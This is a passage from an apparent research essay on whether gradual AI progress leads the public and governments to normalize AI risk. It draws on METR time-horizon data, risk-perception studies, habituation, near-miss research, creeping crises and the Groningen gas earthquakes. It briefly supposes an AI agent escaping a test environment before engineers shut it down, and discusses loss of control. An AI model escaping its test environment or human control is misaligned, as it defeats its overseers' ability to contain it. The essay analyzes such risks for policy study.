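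Users see a lot of variation from task to task. METR reports that on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. Someone who happened to try mostly tasks from the failing third could conclude that the model is weak. But this variation hides progress only from people who try a few tasks and give up, because those who keep trying will find that tasks that used to fail now work.

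This argument is weakest in the lag it assumes. The third week of March comes once a year, so five years of unusual weather in that week gave people only about five chances to get used to it, or somewhat more if the neighboring weeks were unusual too. The Twitter data cannot show whether people adjusted because five years had passed or because they had experienced the unusual weather about five times. If repetition drives the adjustment, someone who uses AI every day might get used to a new model within two weeks, which at a four-month doubling time would leave a felt difference of only 8%.

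Americans stop remarking on the weather because it changes very slowly, but a person who got used to AI advances within two weeks would be calm because they adjust very fast. The weather research provides no evidence that people adjust to anything in two weeks. If people have come to see rapid AI progress as normal, the cause must be something other than slow change hidden by ordinary variation. It may be habituation, which can happen even when the underlying change is large.

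Another is that people expect the progress. In the model so far, their idea of normal is a past state, but it could also include a trend. If someone expects growth of g a year, the felt difference becomes (r − g) × L, which is zero when they have the trend right, even if their information is years old. Only growth faster than expected will surprise them. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes such a case. A forecaster who knew METR's trend had guessed that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Claude Opus 4.6 then arrived in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, only one doubling short of the median guess.

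A person can correctly predict that a danger will grow and fear it all the more, so a forecaster's lack of surprise should not count as evidence that the public has normalized AI.

### What users can notice

All of this assumes that people perceive something like the time horizon, but most users probably do not. They give AI tasks from their own work and lives, and notice how often it succeeds.

A simple success curve shows how much this matters. METR fits a curve for each model on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. For illustration, if a model with a 50% horizon of H completes a task of length t with probability H / (H + t), its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. That is roughly the ratio for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizons were about 4 hours at 80% and 16 hours at 50%. On this illustrative curve, the horizons Lee lists give these success rates.

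| Length of the user's task | GPT-4 (2023) | o1 (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 44% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 6% | 40% | 75% | 92% |
| 8 hours | 1% | 8% | 27% | 60% |

Someone who uses AI for five-minute tasks would have seen most of the improvement by the end of 2024. Between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew eighteenfold, but this user's success rate rose only from 89% to 99%. For a programmer with eight-hour tasks, the success rate would have risen from 8% to 60%. The first user could be calm without a shifted baseline, because they could remember exactly how well o1 worked and still think, correctly, that AI had become only a little better at what they ask of it.

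Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data from inside two AI companies. Models reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of that gap comes from who was timed, since an expert working on a familiar project finishes much sooner than the contractors METR hires. Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. If so, even professional users feel less change than the table of lags suggests.

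OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks needing four to eight hours. A researcher who gave the agents the same kinds of work in both months would have seen the success rate double or nearly triple in seven months. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models. Two researchers in the same company could therefore reasonably disagree about how good the agents were.

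Judgment is harder to measure and seems to have improved less. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, its staff did not consider any of the results useful. But they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Someone who uses AI mainly for such work might see a year's progress as a change from bad to mediocre.

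Few people follow METR's time horizon chart, and they are an unusual group. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes the chart as an obsession among AI researchers, Wall Street investors and industry watchers. They have watched the trend rise for longer than anyone, yet many of them panicked when METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, thought the panic was unjustified because the chart covers only software tasks, counts a 50% success rate, and showed a model that was close to the existing trend on a broader index. Whether or not the panic was justified, it suggests that following AI closely for years does not reliably stop people from reacting to it.

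Even people who know the figures may not feel that the world has changed. After reading METR's report on Anthropic, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez found "twice as fast" hard to grasp, so she used concrete comparisons in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors). In late 2023, Claude could not look at a photo or search the internet. Two years later, Anthropic reported that Claude had worked alone for more than 30 hours to build a messaging app like Slack. Many of her listeners had probably used both versions without ever comparing them.

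## Familiarity, dread and habituation in judgments of risk

People who have stopped being surprised by AI may still be afraid of it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied why some technologies frighten people more than others, mostly by asking them to rate long lists of hazards, while other researchers have studied habituation. It takes both kinds of research to judge whether everyday contact with AI makes people less afraid of it, and whether that drop in fear is justified.

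### Dread and unfamiliarity

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough*, surveyed 76 people, members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants judged how much each one benefited society, and others judged its risk of death. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 20 meant twice the benefit or risk. Everyone then decided whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to become.

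They also rated every item on nine seven-point scales. These covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well science understands it, how far skill or care can prevent harm, how new the risk is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

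Many of these ratings are correlated. For example, people usually dread hazards that they think kill many people at once. Factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces overlapping measures with a few underlying ones, reduced the nine scales to two factors, which accounted for 80% of the variation between hazards. Later studies grouped the scales slightly differently and named the factors dread risk and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread risk if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and high on unknown risk if it seems new, poorly understood and slow to show its effects.

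Dread affects what people want governments to do more than familiarity does. Slovic (1987) reported in *Perception of risk* that the more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more they wanted it strictly regulated. Experts' risk ratings followed annual deaths much more closely.

Unfamiliarity matters most after an accident. A train crash can kill many people without changing anyone's mind about railways, because people already know roughly how trains fail. In 1979, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time and probably caused few later deaths, if any. It still led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power, because people took it as a sign that the experts did not understand reactors and that worse accidents might follow. Slovic called this kind of warning an accident's signal value. *The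 Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed a framework for how journalists, officials and campaigners can then strengthen or weaken the public response.

If AI follows this pattern, an accident will alarm people most while AI is still unfamiliar. Ten years later, people might react to the same accident more as they do to a train crash.

### What 35 years of familiarity changed

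Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the 1978 survey in August 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. The ranking of the 30 risks had changed little (rank correlation of 0.83), but the average ratings on the nine scales had changed more.

| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Mean in 1978 | Mean in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk understand it (1) or do not (7) | 3.78 | 2.99 |
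| Science understands it (1) or does not (7) | 2.98 | 2.40 |
| New (1) or old (7) | 4.41 | 5.33 |
| Uncontrollable (1) or controllable (7) | 3.73 | 4.32 |
| Kills singly (1) or in large numbers (7) | 2.50 | 3.19 |
| People are calm about it (1) or dread it (7) | 2.85 | 2.84 |

The hazards had become much more familiar, but on average people dreaded them as much as before. Nuclear power is the clearest example. In 1978 it stood far apart from the other items on both factors, but by 2013 it ranked only 10th of 30 on unknown risk. Its dread rating of 5.28 was still the highest, and only handguns had a higher perceived risk. The Fukushima accident of 2011 may have helped sustain that dread, so the result doesn't cleanly show what happens after decades without harm.

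People had also become more accepting of risk. The share of judgments that a risk was too high fell from 50% to 25.8%. People may have got used to the hazards, but many of the hazards had also become less deadly. Gun deaths in the United States, for instance, fell from 16 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 10.4 in 2011. The two groups of participants were small and very different, and Fox-Glassman and Weber warn against comparing them precisely.

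Their results also count against the idea that familiar hazards always seem safer. In 2013, people rated hazards with higher dread scores as riskier, but those with higher unknown scores as less risky. They rated smoking and handguns, which are among the most familiar hazards, as very dangerous.

However, people who think something is dangerous don't necessarily want it made safer. Participants rated handguns as the highest risk, but their average answer was that handguns needed to be at most 1.1 times safer. That average may hide strong disagreement, because Fox-Glassman and Weber used a geometric mean, in which one person who wants guns to be ten times safer cancels out another who would accept ten times the risk. In 1978, people wanted the largest reductions in the risks they rated highest, but in the 2013 survey, perceived risk and desired reduction were not significantly related. People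 who call AI very risky may therefore not want much done about it.

### AI as many hazards

Nuclear power is a single item on a list of hazards, but AI covers uses that people see very differently. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 1,100 people representative of the German population. Each rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. Participants rated overall risk and benefit rather than dread and unfamiliarity, so the results don't place AI on Slovic's two factors, but they show how widely its perceived risk varies.

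On a scale where 0 is neutral, the average risk rating was +34.7%. People saw the most risk in criminals misusing AI (+68.4%), AI supervising our private life (+67.1%) and AI determining warfare (+66.4%). They saw little risk in AI being humorous (−22.5%) or keeping elderly people company (−5.9%). AI in warfare has most of the features that make people dread a hazard, since it could kill many people who never chose to take the risk, while a chatbot that tells jokes has none of these features. Most people's daily contact with AI is much closer to the chatbot, so growing comfortable with everyday AI won't necessarily make them calmer about AI weapons.

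The comfort might still spread because people find AI beneficial. Brauner and colleagues found that people who saw more benefit in AI saw much less risk (r = −0.64), and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (2024) describes the same relationship in research on many other technologies. A common explanation is that people judge both risk and benefit from their general feeling about a technology. Someone who finds AI useful at work might then lower their estimate of its risks without learning anything about them.

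Research on ordinary products gives some reason to doubt that familiarity reduces dread. *An integrative framework for mapping the psychological landscape of risk perception* had 973 people rate a selection of 54 consumer products. Products rated as more familiar also tended to be rated as more useful and more often used, while severity and worry formed a separate dimension. A product could therefore be familiar, useful and frightening. Few consumer products could cause a catastrophe, though, and newer dangers do not always fit the usual two factors of dread and unknown risk. *Public health crisis as a stress test* found that the nine rating scales did not always group into those factors for COVID-19, mpox and their vaccines.

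### Habituation and sensitization

Someone who moves to a flat beside a railway may wake at every train in the first week and sleep through them by the second month. Habituation usually happens faster when the stimulus is weak and frequent, and the response tends to return after a long enough break or when the stimulus changes. The sleeper who ignores trains will still wake to breaking glass, which shows that he has not gone deaf or become too tired to react.

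Repetition can also have the opposite effect, called sensitization, in which a strong or painful stimulus makes later responses stronger. After a burglary, the same person may wake at every creak. A series of AI incidents could therefore make people either less or more alarmed by later ones, probably depending on how much harm the incidents do and how directly people are affected.

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Security Under Compound Threats*, cite experiments in which people paid less attention to a security warning as it reappeared, but kept paying attention if its appearance varied. A new AI model often arrives in the same chat window as the old one, so it looks the same to users even if its abilities have doubled. They are more likely to notice a system that does a new kind of thing, such as breaking into a company's computers.

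An experiment on rats more closely resembles gradual progress. In *Habituation of startle response under incremental sequence of stimulus intensities*, Davis and Wagner (1969) found that rats startled less at a loud tone if the earlier tones had gradually grown louder than if they had all been loud. Gradual escalation can therefore weaken a reflex more than repeated exposure to the full stimulus, although a startle reflex is very different from a judgment about a technology.

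### When escaping harm looks like safety

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people often become bolder after a near miss, in which something bad almost happens. Unlike habituation, in which nothing bad happens, a near miss reveals a danger that people might have overlooked, so it ought to make them more careful.

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) describes an experiment in which participants evaluated the manager of a spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only through luck. Participants judged the lucky manager much as they judged the successful one, and more favorably than the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to keep driving a Mars rover when a storm might damage it. The stated odds of damage were the same for everyone,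 but those who knew that earlier drives in similar conditions had ended without damage were more willing to drive on. They worried less about the odds, though they did not think the odds had improved.

How people interpret a near miss seems to affect how cautious they are afterwards. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied choices about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more.

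Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment and engineers shut it down before it does serious damage. One official may conclude that the safeguards worked, and another that the agent would have caused a disaster if the engineers had been slower. Dillon and Tinsley's results suggest that people are more likely to draw the first conclusion, but their experiments used imagined scenarios with clear odds, and nobody knows the odds for AI. Repeated incidents of this kind can lead to normalization of deviance, in which an organization's staff come to accept departures from their own safety rules.

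### Fear that fades with and without knowledge

People are sometimes right to become less afraid of a danger. Meng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of habituation. In adaptive habituation, people become less afraid because they have learned more about the danger. In erosive habituation, they become less afraid only because time has passed and they have seen nothing bad happen. The weather research similarly distinguished people who had adapted to the cold from people who had merely stopped commenting on it.

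Meng and colleagues interviewed 19 North Koreans living in China without legal status. They depend on phones to find work and reach their families, but phones could also expose them to the Chinese police, who might send them back, or to North Korean agents. Most of them took strict precautions at first. Among the nine who had lived in China for at least three years, six had relaxed these precautions without understanding the surveillance any better. One recalled, "I just got less scared as time went on." Two others had learned how the surveillance worked and replaced general avoidance with more precise precautions. The ninth was still highly vigilant and found it exhausting.

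For these people, the absence of visible harm was poor evidence of safety, because harm could come long after its cause. A call record might have no effect for years and then help the police after an arrest. Anyone the authorities had already caught and deported was also missing from the interviews, and probably from the daily lives of those who remained, so those who remained mostly saw people who had not been caught.

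The two kinds of habituation are less distinct than they sound. One person whom Meng and colleagues quote as an example of adaptive habituation mainly credited learning, but also reasoned that their own habits had not yet led to arrest. The study is small, relies on people's memories of how their fears changed, and concerns a danger very unlike AI.

### What daily users of AI can learn from nothing going wrong

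People who use AI every day probably both learn about its risks and get used to them. Someone who discovers that a chatbot invents references and starts checking them has replaced a vague distrust with a specific precaution. But a user who worried about pasting confidential documents into it, and stopped worrying after doing so for a year, has learned very little, since they might never have found out about a leak.

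An uneventful record puts a rough upper limit on the risk. If each session has a probability p of causing visible harm, the chance of n harmless sessions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p is greater than about 3/n. A person who has had ten harmless sessions a day for three years (10,950 sessions) can be fairly confident that the risk per session is below about 1 in 3,650. That is a sound reason to stop worrying about sessions like those. The combined records of millions of users can rule out much smaller risks.

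The calculation works only if the harm would be visible and future sessions resemble past ones. It doesn't cover dangers that first appear in more capable models, which are the ones people who worry about AI takeoff have in mind. A user's calm could therefore be reasonable with today's chatbot but erode the caution needed with its successors.

Surveys have found that people who know AI better tend to fear it less, but the relationship is weak. Brauner and colleagues measured AI readiness, meaning how well people thought they understood AI and could use it. People with higher readiness saw less risk (r = −0.175), but readiness accounted for about 3% of the variation in perceived risk. Brauner and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that linked familiarity and trust to lower perceived risk from AI built for specific tasks.

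Neither result shows that using AI reduces fear. People who are afraid of AI may avoid it and so never become familiar with it. Age may also explain part of the link between readiness and risk, because older Germans felt less ready for AI and saw more risk in it. The correlations that Brauner and colleagues report imply a link of only about −0.13 when age is held constant. To find out whether use changes fear, researchers would have to follow the same people from before they started using AI, or give access to a randomly chosen group.

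In a Harvard study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the same people twice, but between the surveys people heard more about the risk of AI rather than using AI more. They were the audience of a March 2026 event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

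Among the 89 people whose answers could be matched, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) did not change their answer. Those who had heard least about the subject changed their estimates the most.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
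| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The response was weakest in those who had met the arguments most often. A simple explanation is that newcomers heard more that was new to them, though the pattern also resembles habituation. If repeated exposure had reduced people's fear, the familiar groups should have started with lower estimates, but Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between familiarity and people's initial estimates. The drop among experts comes from only two people.

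The audience was also far from typical. They had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and their average estimate beforehand was three times the 16.2% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. People bored with the subject would probably have stayed at home, so the sample may be missing those who had become habituated. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk, and some people may have raised their answers because they sensed that the speaker, one of the study's two authors, hoped they would. Kestin and Soares took the second survey straight after the event, when any alarm would have been fresh, so it can't show whether the newcomers were still more worried a month later.

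## How governments respond to threats that grow slowly

Governments can neglect a slow threat even if nobody in them has got used to it. Ministers can attend to only a few problems at once, officials need agreement and money before they can act, and a politician who admits a danger exists may be blamed for it. Research on these obstacles partly supports the worry that governments will respond too slowly to gradual AI progress, since they often ignore warnings for years. But they also sometimes reverse policy abruptly, even when the threat has not suddenly grown.

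### Creeping crises

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space, produces precursor events, receives varying attention, and gets only a partial or insufficient response from the authorities. The definition covers both the damage a threat could do and whether people regard it as a crisis, and either can change without the other.

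A creeping crisis has a long incubation and, unlike an explosion, no obvious beginning. The potential for damage builds up, sometimes in bursts separated by pauses or reversals, and often in a place or system that the eventual victims are not watching. Precursor events are smaller incidents with the same underlying cause, such as forest fires in a warming climate. People often see the connection only after the larger crisis has arrived.

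Experts, journalists, voters and politicians may notice the threat at different times. The Reagan administration began to treat AIDS as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985, although many Americans had already died. His death barely changed the size of the epidemic, but politicians paid much more attention to it afterward.

Because the definition counts a threat as a creeping crisis only when authorities have responded insufficiently, every example will involve some failure. The examples can therefore show how governments mishandle slow threats, but not how often they do so.

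### Why known threats stay unaddressed

When governments fail to act on a slowly growing threat, ignorance is seldom the main reason. *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2021) collects eight case studies, on subjects from antimicrobial resistance to cyberattacks. In each case, the researchers easily found a network of experts who seemed to understand the threat.

One obstacle is that nobody in government is clearly responsible for the threat. *The Twilight Zone between crisis and risk management* (Boin and Lodge, 2019) points out that governments have risk managers for well-defined dangers that are not urgent, and crisis managers for urgent and uncertain ones. A creeping crisis is uncertain but not urgent, so risk managers cannot calculate its probability and crisis managers have no emergency to respond to. Both can reasonably leave it to someone else.

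Politicians have their own reasons to wait. A minister who declares a crisis becomes responsible for solving it and has to explain why nobody acted earlier. If the worst is likely to come after the next election, saying nothing may be safer for the minister. Acting early is also risky because the public may lose trust in a government that imposes drastic measures against a danger that never arrives.

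Precursor events can make matters worse by giving officials something easier to fix. After two planes nearly collide at a busy airport, investigators may blame an inattentive controller and close the case, even when the real problem is that too many planes use the airport. Officials may then relax because they have solved the smaller problem.

Threats are hardest to address when they come from something society depends on. Cheap antibiotics, personal data and fossil fuels bring benefits that people would miss immediately, but the harm is uncertain and further off. Politicians who see no acceptable way to give up the benefits may prefer not to discuss the harm. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky summed this up as "no solution, no problem".

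### The Groningen earthquakes

The Groningen gas field in the northern Netherlands involved nearly all these obstacles at once. Alexander Verdoes and Arjen Boin tell its history in a chapter of *Understanding the Creeping Crisis*. The field was one of the largest in the world, and extraction began in 1963, four years after its discovery. NAM, a joint venture of Shell and ExxonMobil, extracted the gas under an agreement with the state. At the peak in the 1980s, gas provided about 18% of state revenue, and many Belgian, French and German households also relied on it.

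Earthquakes do not occur naturally in that part of the country. When residents felt small tremors, ministers suggested that fighter jets were breaking the sound barrier. In December 1986 a quake of magnitude 2.8 struck near a smaller gas field at Assen, and Van der Sluis, a geographer in the provincial assembly, blamed gas extraction. NAM suggested that he was an ignorant geography teacher. An official investigation accepted the link in 1993 but concluded that the quakes were no cause for concern and could not exceed magnitude 3.3, a limit that experts then had to raise repeatedly.

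| Year of estimate | Largest quake thought possible | Notable quakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 3.0 | 2.8 in 1986 |
| 1993 | 3.3 | |
| After the 1997 quake | 3.8 | 3.4 in 1997 |
| 2003 | 3.9 | 3.5 in 2006 |
| 2013 | Impossible to estimate | 3.6 in 2012 |

Each whole step on the magnitude scale means a quake ten times as strong, so the official worst case of 2003 was about eight times as strong as that of 1990. No single revision was large enough to make the government reconsider. In 2007 NAM proposed extracting gas until 2068 instead of 2040, and the economics minister agreed, reasoning that NAM could simply compensate people for any damage.

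On 16 August 2012 a magnitude 3.6 quake struck the village of Huizinge, and residents filed about 2,500 damage claims. The following January, the mining regulator advised the government to cut gas production as soon as possible. The economics minister, Kamp, instead ordered 14 studies. He argued that a 20% cut in production would only lower the chance of a magnitude 3.9 quake in the next 14 years from 7% to 5.6%, and would cost the state a great deal during a recession. But those figures imply that the risk would have fallen in proportion to production, so they also supported a much deeper cut. In late 2013 it became known that the gas company, NAM, was extracting a record amount.

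Pressure then grew outside the ministry. Residents, who had founded a campaign group in 2009, won national media attention. In 2015 the highest administrative court ruled that production should fall, and a 2016 law required NAM to prove that its quakes had not caused the damage people reported. By the end of 2017 NAM had to pay about €1.2 billion in compensation, and strengthening some 22,000 buildings would cost about €10 billion more. In January 2018 a magnitude 3.4 quake struck Zeerijp, and the economics minister, Eric Wiebes, decided to end extraction. In late 2020 the government planned to stop production in 2022, 46 years earlier than NAM had planned.

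The Zeerijp quake was weaker than the one at Huizinge, and no stronger than the one in 1997 at a smaller field in a neighboring province. But since 2012, damage had accumulated, the public had grown more distrustful, and the cost of continuing extraction had risen. The government therefore made an abrupt decision even though the threat had not changed abruptly. The decision still depended on events, since the tremors kept the issue alive and Huizinge made it a national one. Residents would have had nothing to complain about if the hazard had grown for decades without causing damage.

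### Attention cycles and policy windows

Public attention can also rise and fall with little connection to the size of a threat. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages. In Matthew Cahn's summary, only experts and advocates recognize the problem at first. Some crisis then brings it to the public, which responds with alarm and enthusiasm for solving it. Support softens as people realize what a solution would cost, and then interest declines. Finally, the problem gets only occasional attention for a long period.

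Governments tend to act while the public cares. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that organizations were most active on an issue during the peak of public concern or immediately after it. Laws and agencies that governments create during this period may outlast the public's interest. But concern about a slowly growing threat may peak too early. People could become alarmed about AI while its dangers are still small, learn what they would have to give up to restrain it, and lose interest before the dangers become large. The argument about gradual progress concerns people never becoming alarmed, but early alarm could lead to the same result.

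In 1984, John Kingdon explained why attention to a problem sometimes fails to change policy. Public worry about problems, work on solutions and politicians' interests develop largely separately. Governments change policy when the three come together, often because a sudden, harmful event that everyone notices (a focusing event) opens what Kingdon called a policy window. If no workable solution is ready, the window closes without a change in policy.

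Groningen fits this account well. In 2013 the country was paying attention to the problem, but the government could not quickly replace the gas. Dutch equipment and much of the equipment abroad ran on Groningen's unusually low-energy gas, and the country could not dilute enough other gas with nitrogen to match it. Ending extraction depended on building new nitrogen plants and on foreign contracts expiring. By 2018 Wiebes had a way to end extraction over several years, which Kamp had lacked.

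### Punctuated equilibrium

In Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium, the account most directly relevant to gradual threats, policies stay almost the same for long periods and then change a great deal at once. In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) attribute this pattern to disproportionate information processing, in which governments underreact to most of the information they receive and overreact to some of it.

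Policy resists change at first because attention is scarce, new policies need the agreement of many people, and those who benefit from the old policy defend it. Small signs of trouble cannot overcome this resistance, so policy stays the same while the problem grows. People who lose out try to change how others see the problem, or take it to a different institution. In Groningen, they recast a source of national income as a threat to safety and took their case from NAM to the media and the courts. Once enough people pay attention, more join in, and the resistance gives way. The resulting policy change is large because it has to make up for years of inaction.

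Suppose a problem worsens by one unit a year, and a government acts only when its policy is ten units out of date. Policy stays the same for nine years and jumps by ten units in the tenth, even though the problem worsens no faster that year than in any other. If resistance to change doubles that threshold, the government waits twice as long and then makes a correction twice as large.

This illustration assumes that the government compares the present problem with its old policy. If officials instead compare it with conditions four years ago, as Americans seem to do with the weather, they never see a gap of more than four units and never act. Pressure can build only if past errors leave evidence that persists even when the baseline shifts. In Groningen, that evidence was cracked walls, damage claims and seismometer records. For AI, it could be financial losses or a growing list of break-ins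 by AI agents. A capability that has not yet harmed anyone leaves no such evidence unless somebody tracks it.

The main statistical evidence for punctuated equilibrium comes from public budgets. In the Danish budget of 1985–86, for example, the median change across programs was 1.4%, but energy and environment lost more than 20%, while the foreign affairs and justice ministries gained 13% (Breunig, 2006).

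If governments responded to every signal in proportion, budget changes would roughly follow a bell curve, because each would typically be the sum of many small influences. Across many programs and years, actual budgets show more tiny and very large changes than a bell curve would predict, and fewer moderate ones. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found this pattern in many Western democracies, under both presidential and parliamentary systems and at different levels of government.

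They described it with a power function, in which doubling the size of a change always divides its frequency by the same factor. A bell curve falls much faster at the extremes, so a change of five standard deviations would occur about once in 1.7 million cases. The exact shape is open to doubt. In *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) urged caution about reading power laws into budget data, and Workman and Thomas (2024) describe a continuing debate over how to measure the extremes. But the theory only requires that very large changes be much more common than a bell curve predicts, and *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public* (2014) reports that this result is highly robust.

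Comparisons between institutions somewhat support the idea that resistance causes the jumps. Jones and colleagues found that differences between countries' budget patterns matched differences in their formal institutions. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that resistance in the United States, Belgium and Denmark increased at later stages of policymaking. A parliament might therefore debate AI long before it passes a law or spends much money. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgeting in Authoritarian and Democratic Brazil* (Rey, Epp and Baumgartner, 2015) found that Brazil's budgets became modestly less prone to extreme changes after its transition to democracy, and attributed this partly to a democracy's greater ability to process information.

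However, budgets do not show why a change was large. A war, a recession or an election can also move money abruptly, and *Explaining Punctuations* (2013) considers several possible causes. Denmark's cut to energy and environment spending may not have corrected an old mistake. Baumgartner (2012) suggests that a single process could produce both routine and dramatic policy changes, in which case a dramatic change would not need a special cause. The budget data are consistent with this but cannot establish it. They show that abrupt policy change is common, but the evidence that slowly building pressure can cause it comes mostly from case histories such as Groningen's.

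### AI as a creeping crisis

Very little research applies the creeping-crisis concept to AI. An online essay that does so directly, *Drifting Into Failure or Directing Towards Success* (2025), argues that AI already threatens shared values through deepfakes and biased data, and that incidents could escalate into a crisis if people normalize and overlook them. The essay doesn't test this interpretation, and its examples may not be precursors of the danger that worries people concerned about takeoff. A person who makes a deepfake is using AI as intended, whereas an AI that escapes human control is not doing what its developers wanted. Reducing deepfakes might therefore do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

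Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explores how harms such as disinformation and concentrated wealth and power could worsen one another until together they caused or amounted to a catastrophe. If AI becomes catastrophic in this way, today's harms are early parts of the catastrophe, and tracking them would be useful. They would be a much poorer guide to a sudden loss of control.

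Governments have sometimes reacted to AI without waiting for a disaster. In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) found that Britain changed its approach to AI governance in response to a perceived crisis after companies released prominent generative models in late 2022 and early 2023. This is some evidence that governments can become alarmed without a catastrophe, but weaker evidence that they can do so without a sudden change, because the releases seemed sudden to much of the public even if the progress behind them had been fairly smooth.

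International efforts face more resistance. *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), a report from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that countries pursuing growth do not want regulation to slow them down, and that rivals cannot trust each other to limit military uses. It concludes that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become possible only when the consequences of inaction become too severe. Because crises more often activate existing mechanisms than create new ones, the report recommends preparing treaties and other agreements beforehand, so that politicians have a solution to adopt when a policy window opens.

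Frequent warnings may make such a window harder to open. Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, argues that international AI governance already has too many principles, declarations and advisory bodies without binding authority. He compares their repeated urgent language to crying wolf. Officials who have signed several urgent declarations that required no action could easily treat the next one as routine.

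### Whether a late response comes in time

If pressure can build up as it did in Groningen, gradual AI progress could lead to an abrupt political response without a sudden jump in capability. This weakens the premise that people become alarmed only after such a jump, but the response could still come too late if the danger grows faster than institutions can act.

Suppose the danger doubles every d months, politicians become alarmed when it reaches level A, and their response takes effect D months later. By then the danger has reached

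A × 2^(D/d).

Let X be the level of danger beyond which people can no longer control it. The response comes in time only if D is less than d × log₂(X/A). The table shows how much the danger grows between alarm and effective response. Its last column uses the 65 months between the Huizinge and Zeerijp earthquakes.

| Danger doubles every | Response takes 6 months | 2 years | 65 months |
|---|---|---|---|
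| 10 years | 1.04 times | 1.15 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 4 times | 43 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 64 times | about 78,000 times |

The time horizons of AI models have recently doubled roughly every four months. Nobody knows whether the danger from AI grows at the same rate, and it may not grow smoothly. The magnitude of the strongest quakes in the northern Netherlands rose only from 3.4 to 3.6 between 1997 and 2012. The government's delay in stopping gas extraction there greatly harmed residents, but it could still end the extraction when it finally decided to.

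The delay also varies. Governments closed much of public life within weeks during the COVID-19 pandemic, while the Dutch needed years to replace Groningen's gas. If a danger doubled every four months and the response took two years, politicians would have to become alarmed when the danger was still below one sixty-fourth of the uncontrollable level. If the response took six months, they could wait until it was about a third of that level. Preparing laws, inspectors and technical controls in advance would therefore let governments respond in time even if politicians became alarmed later.

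## Slow hazards that societies did and did not bring under control

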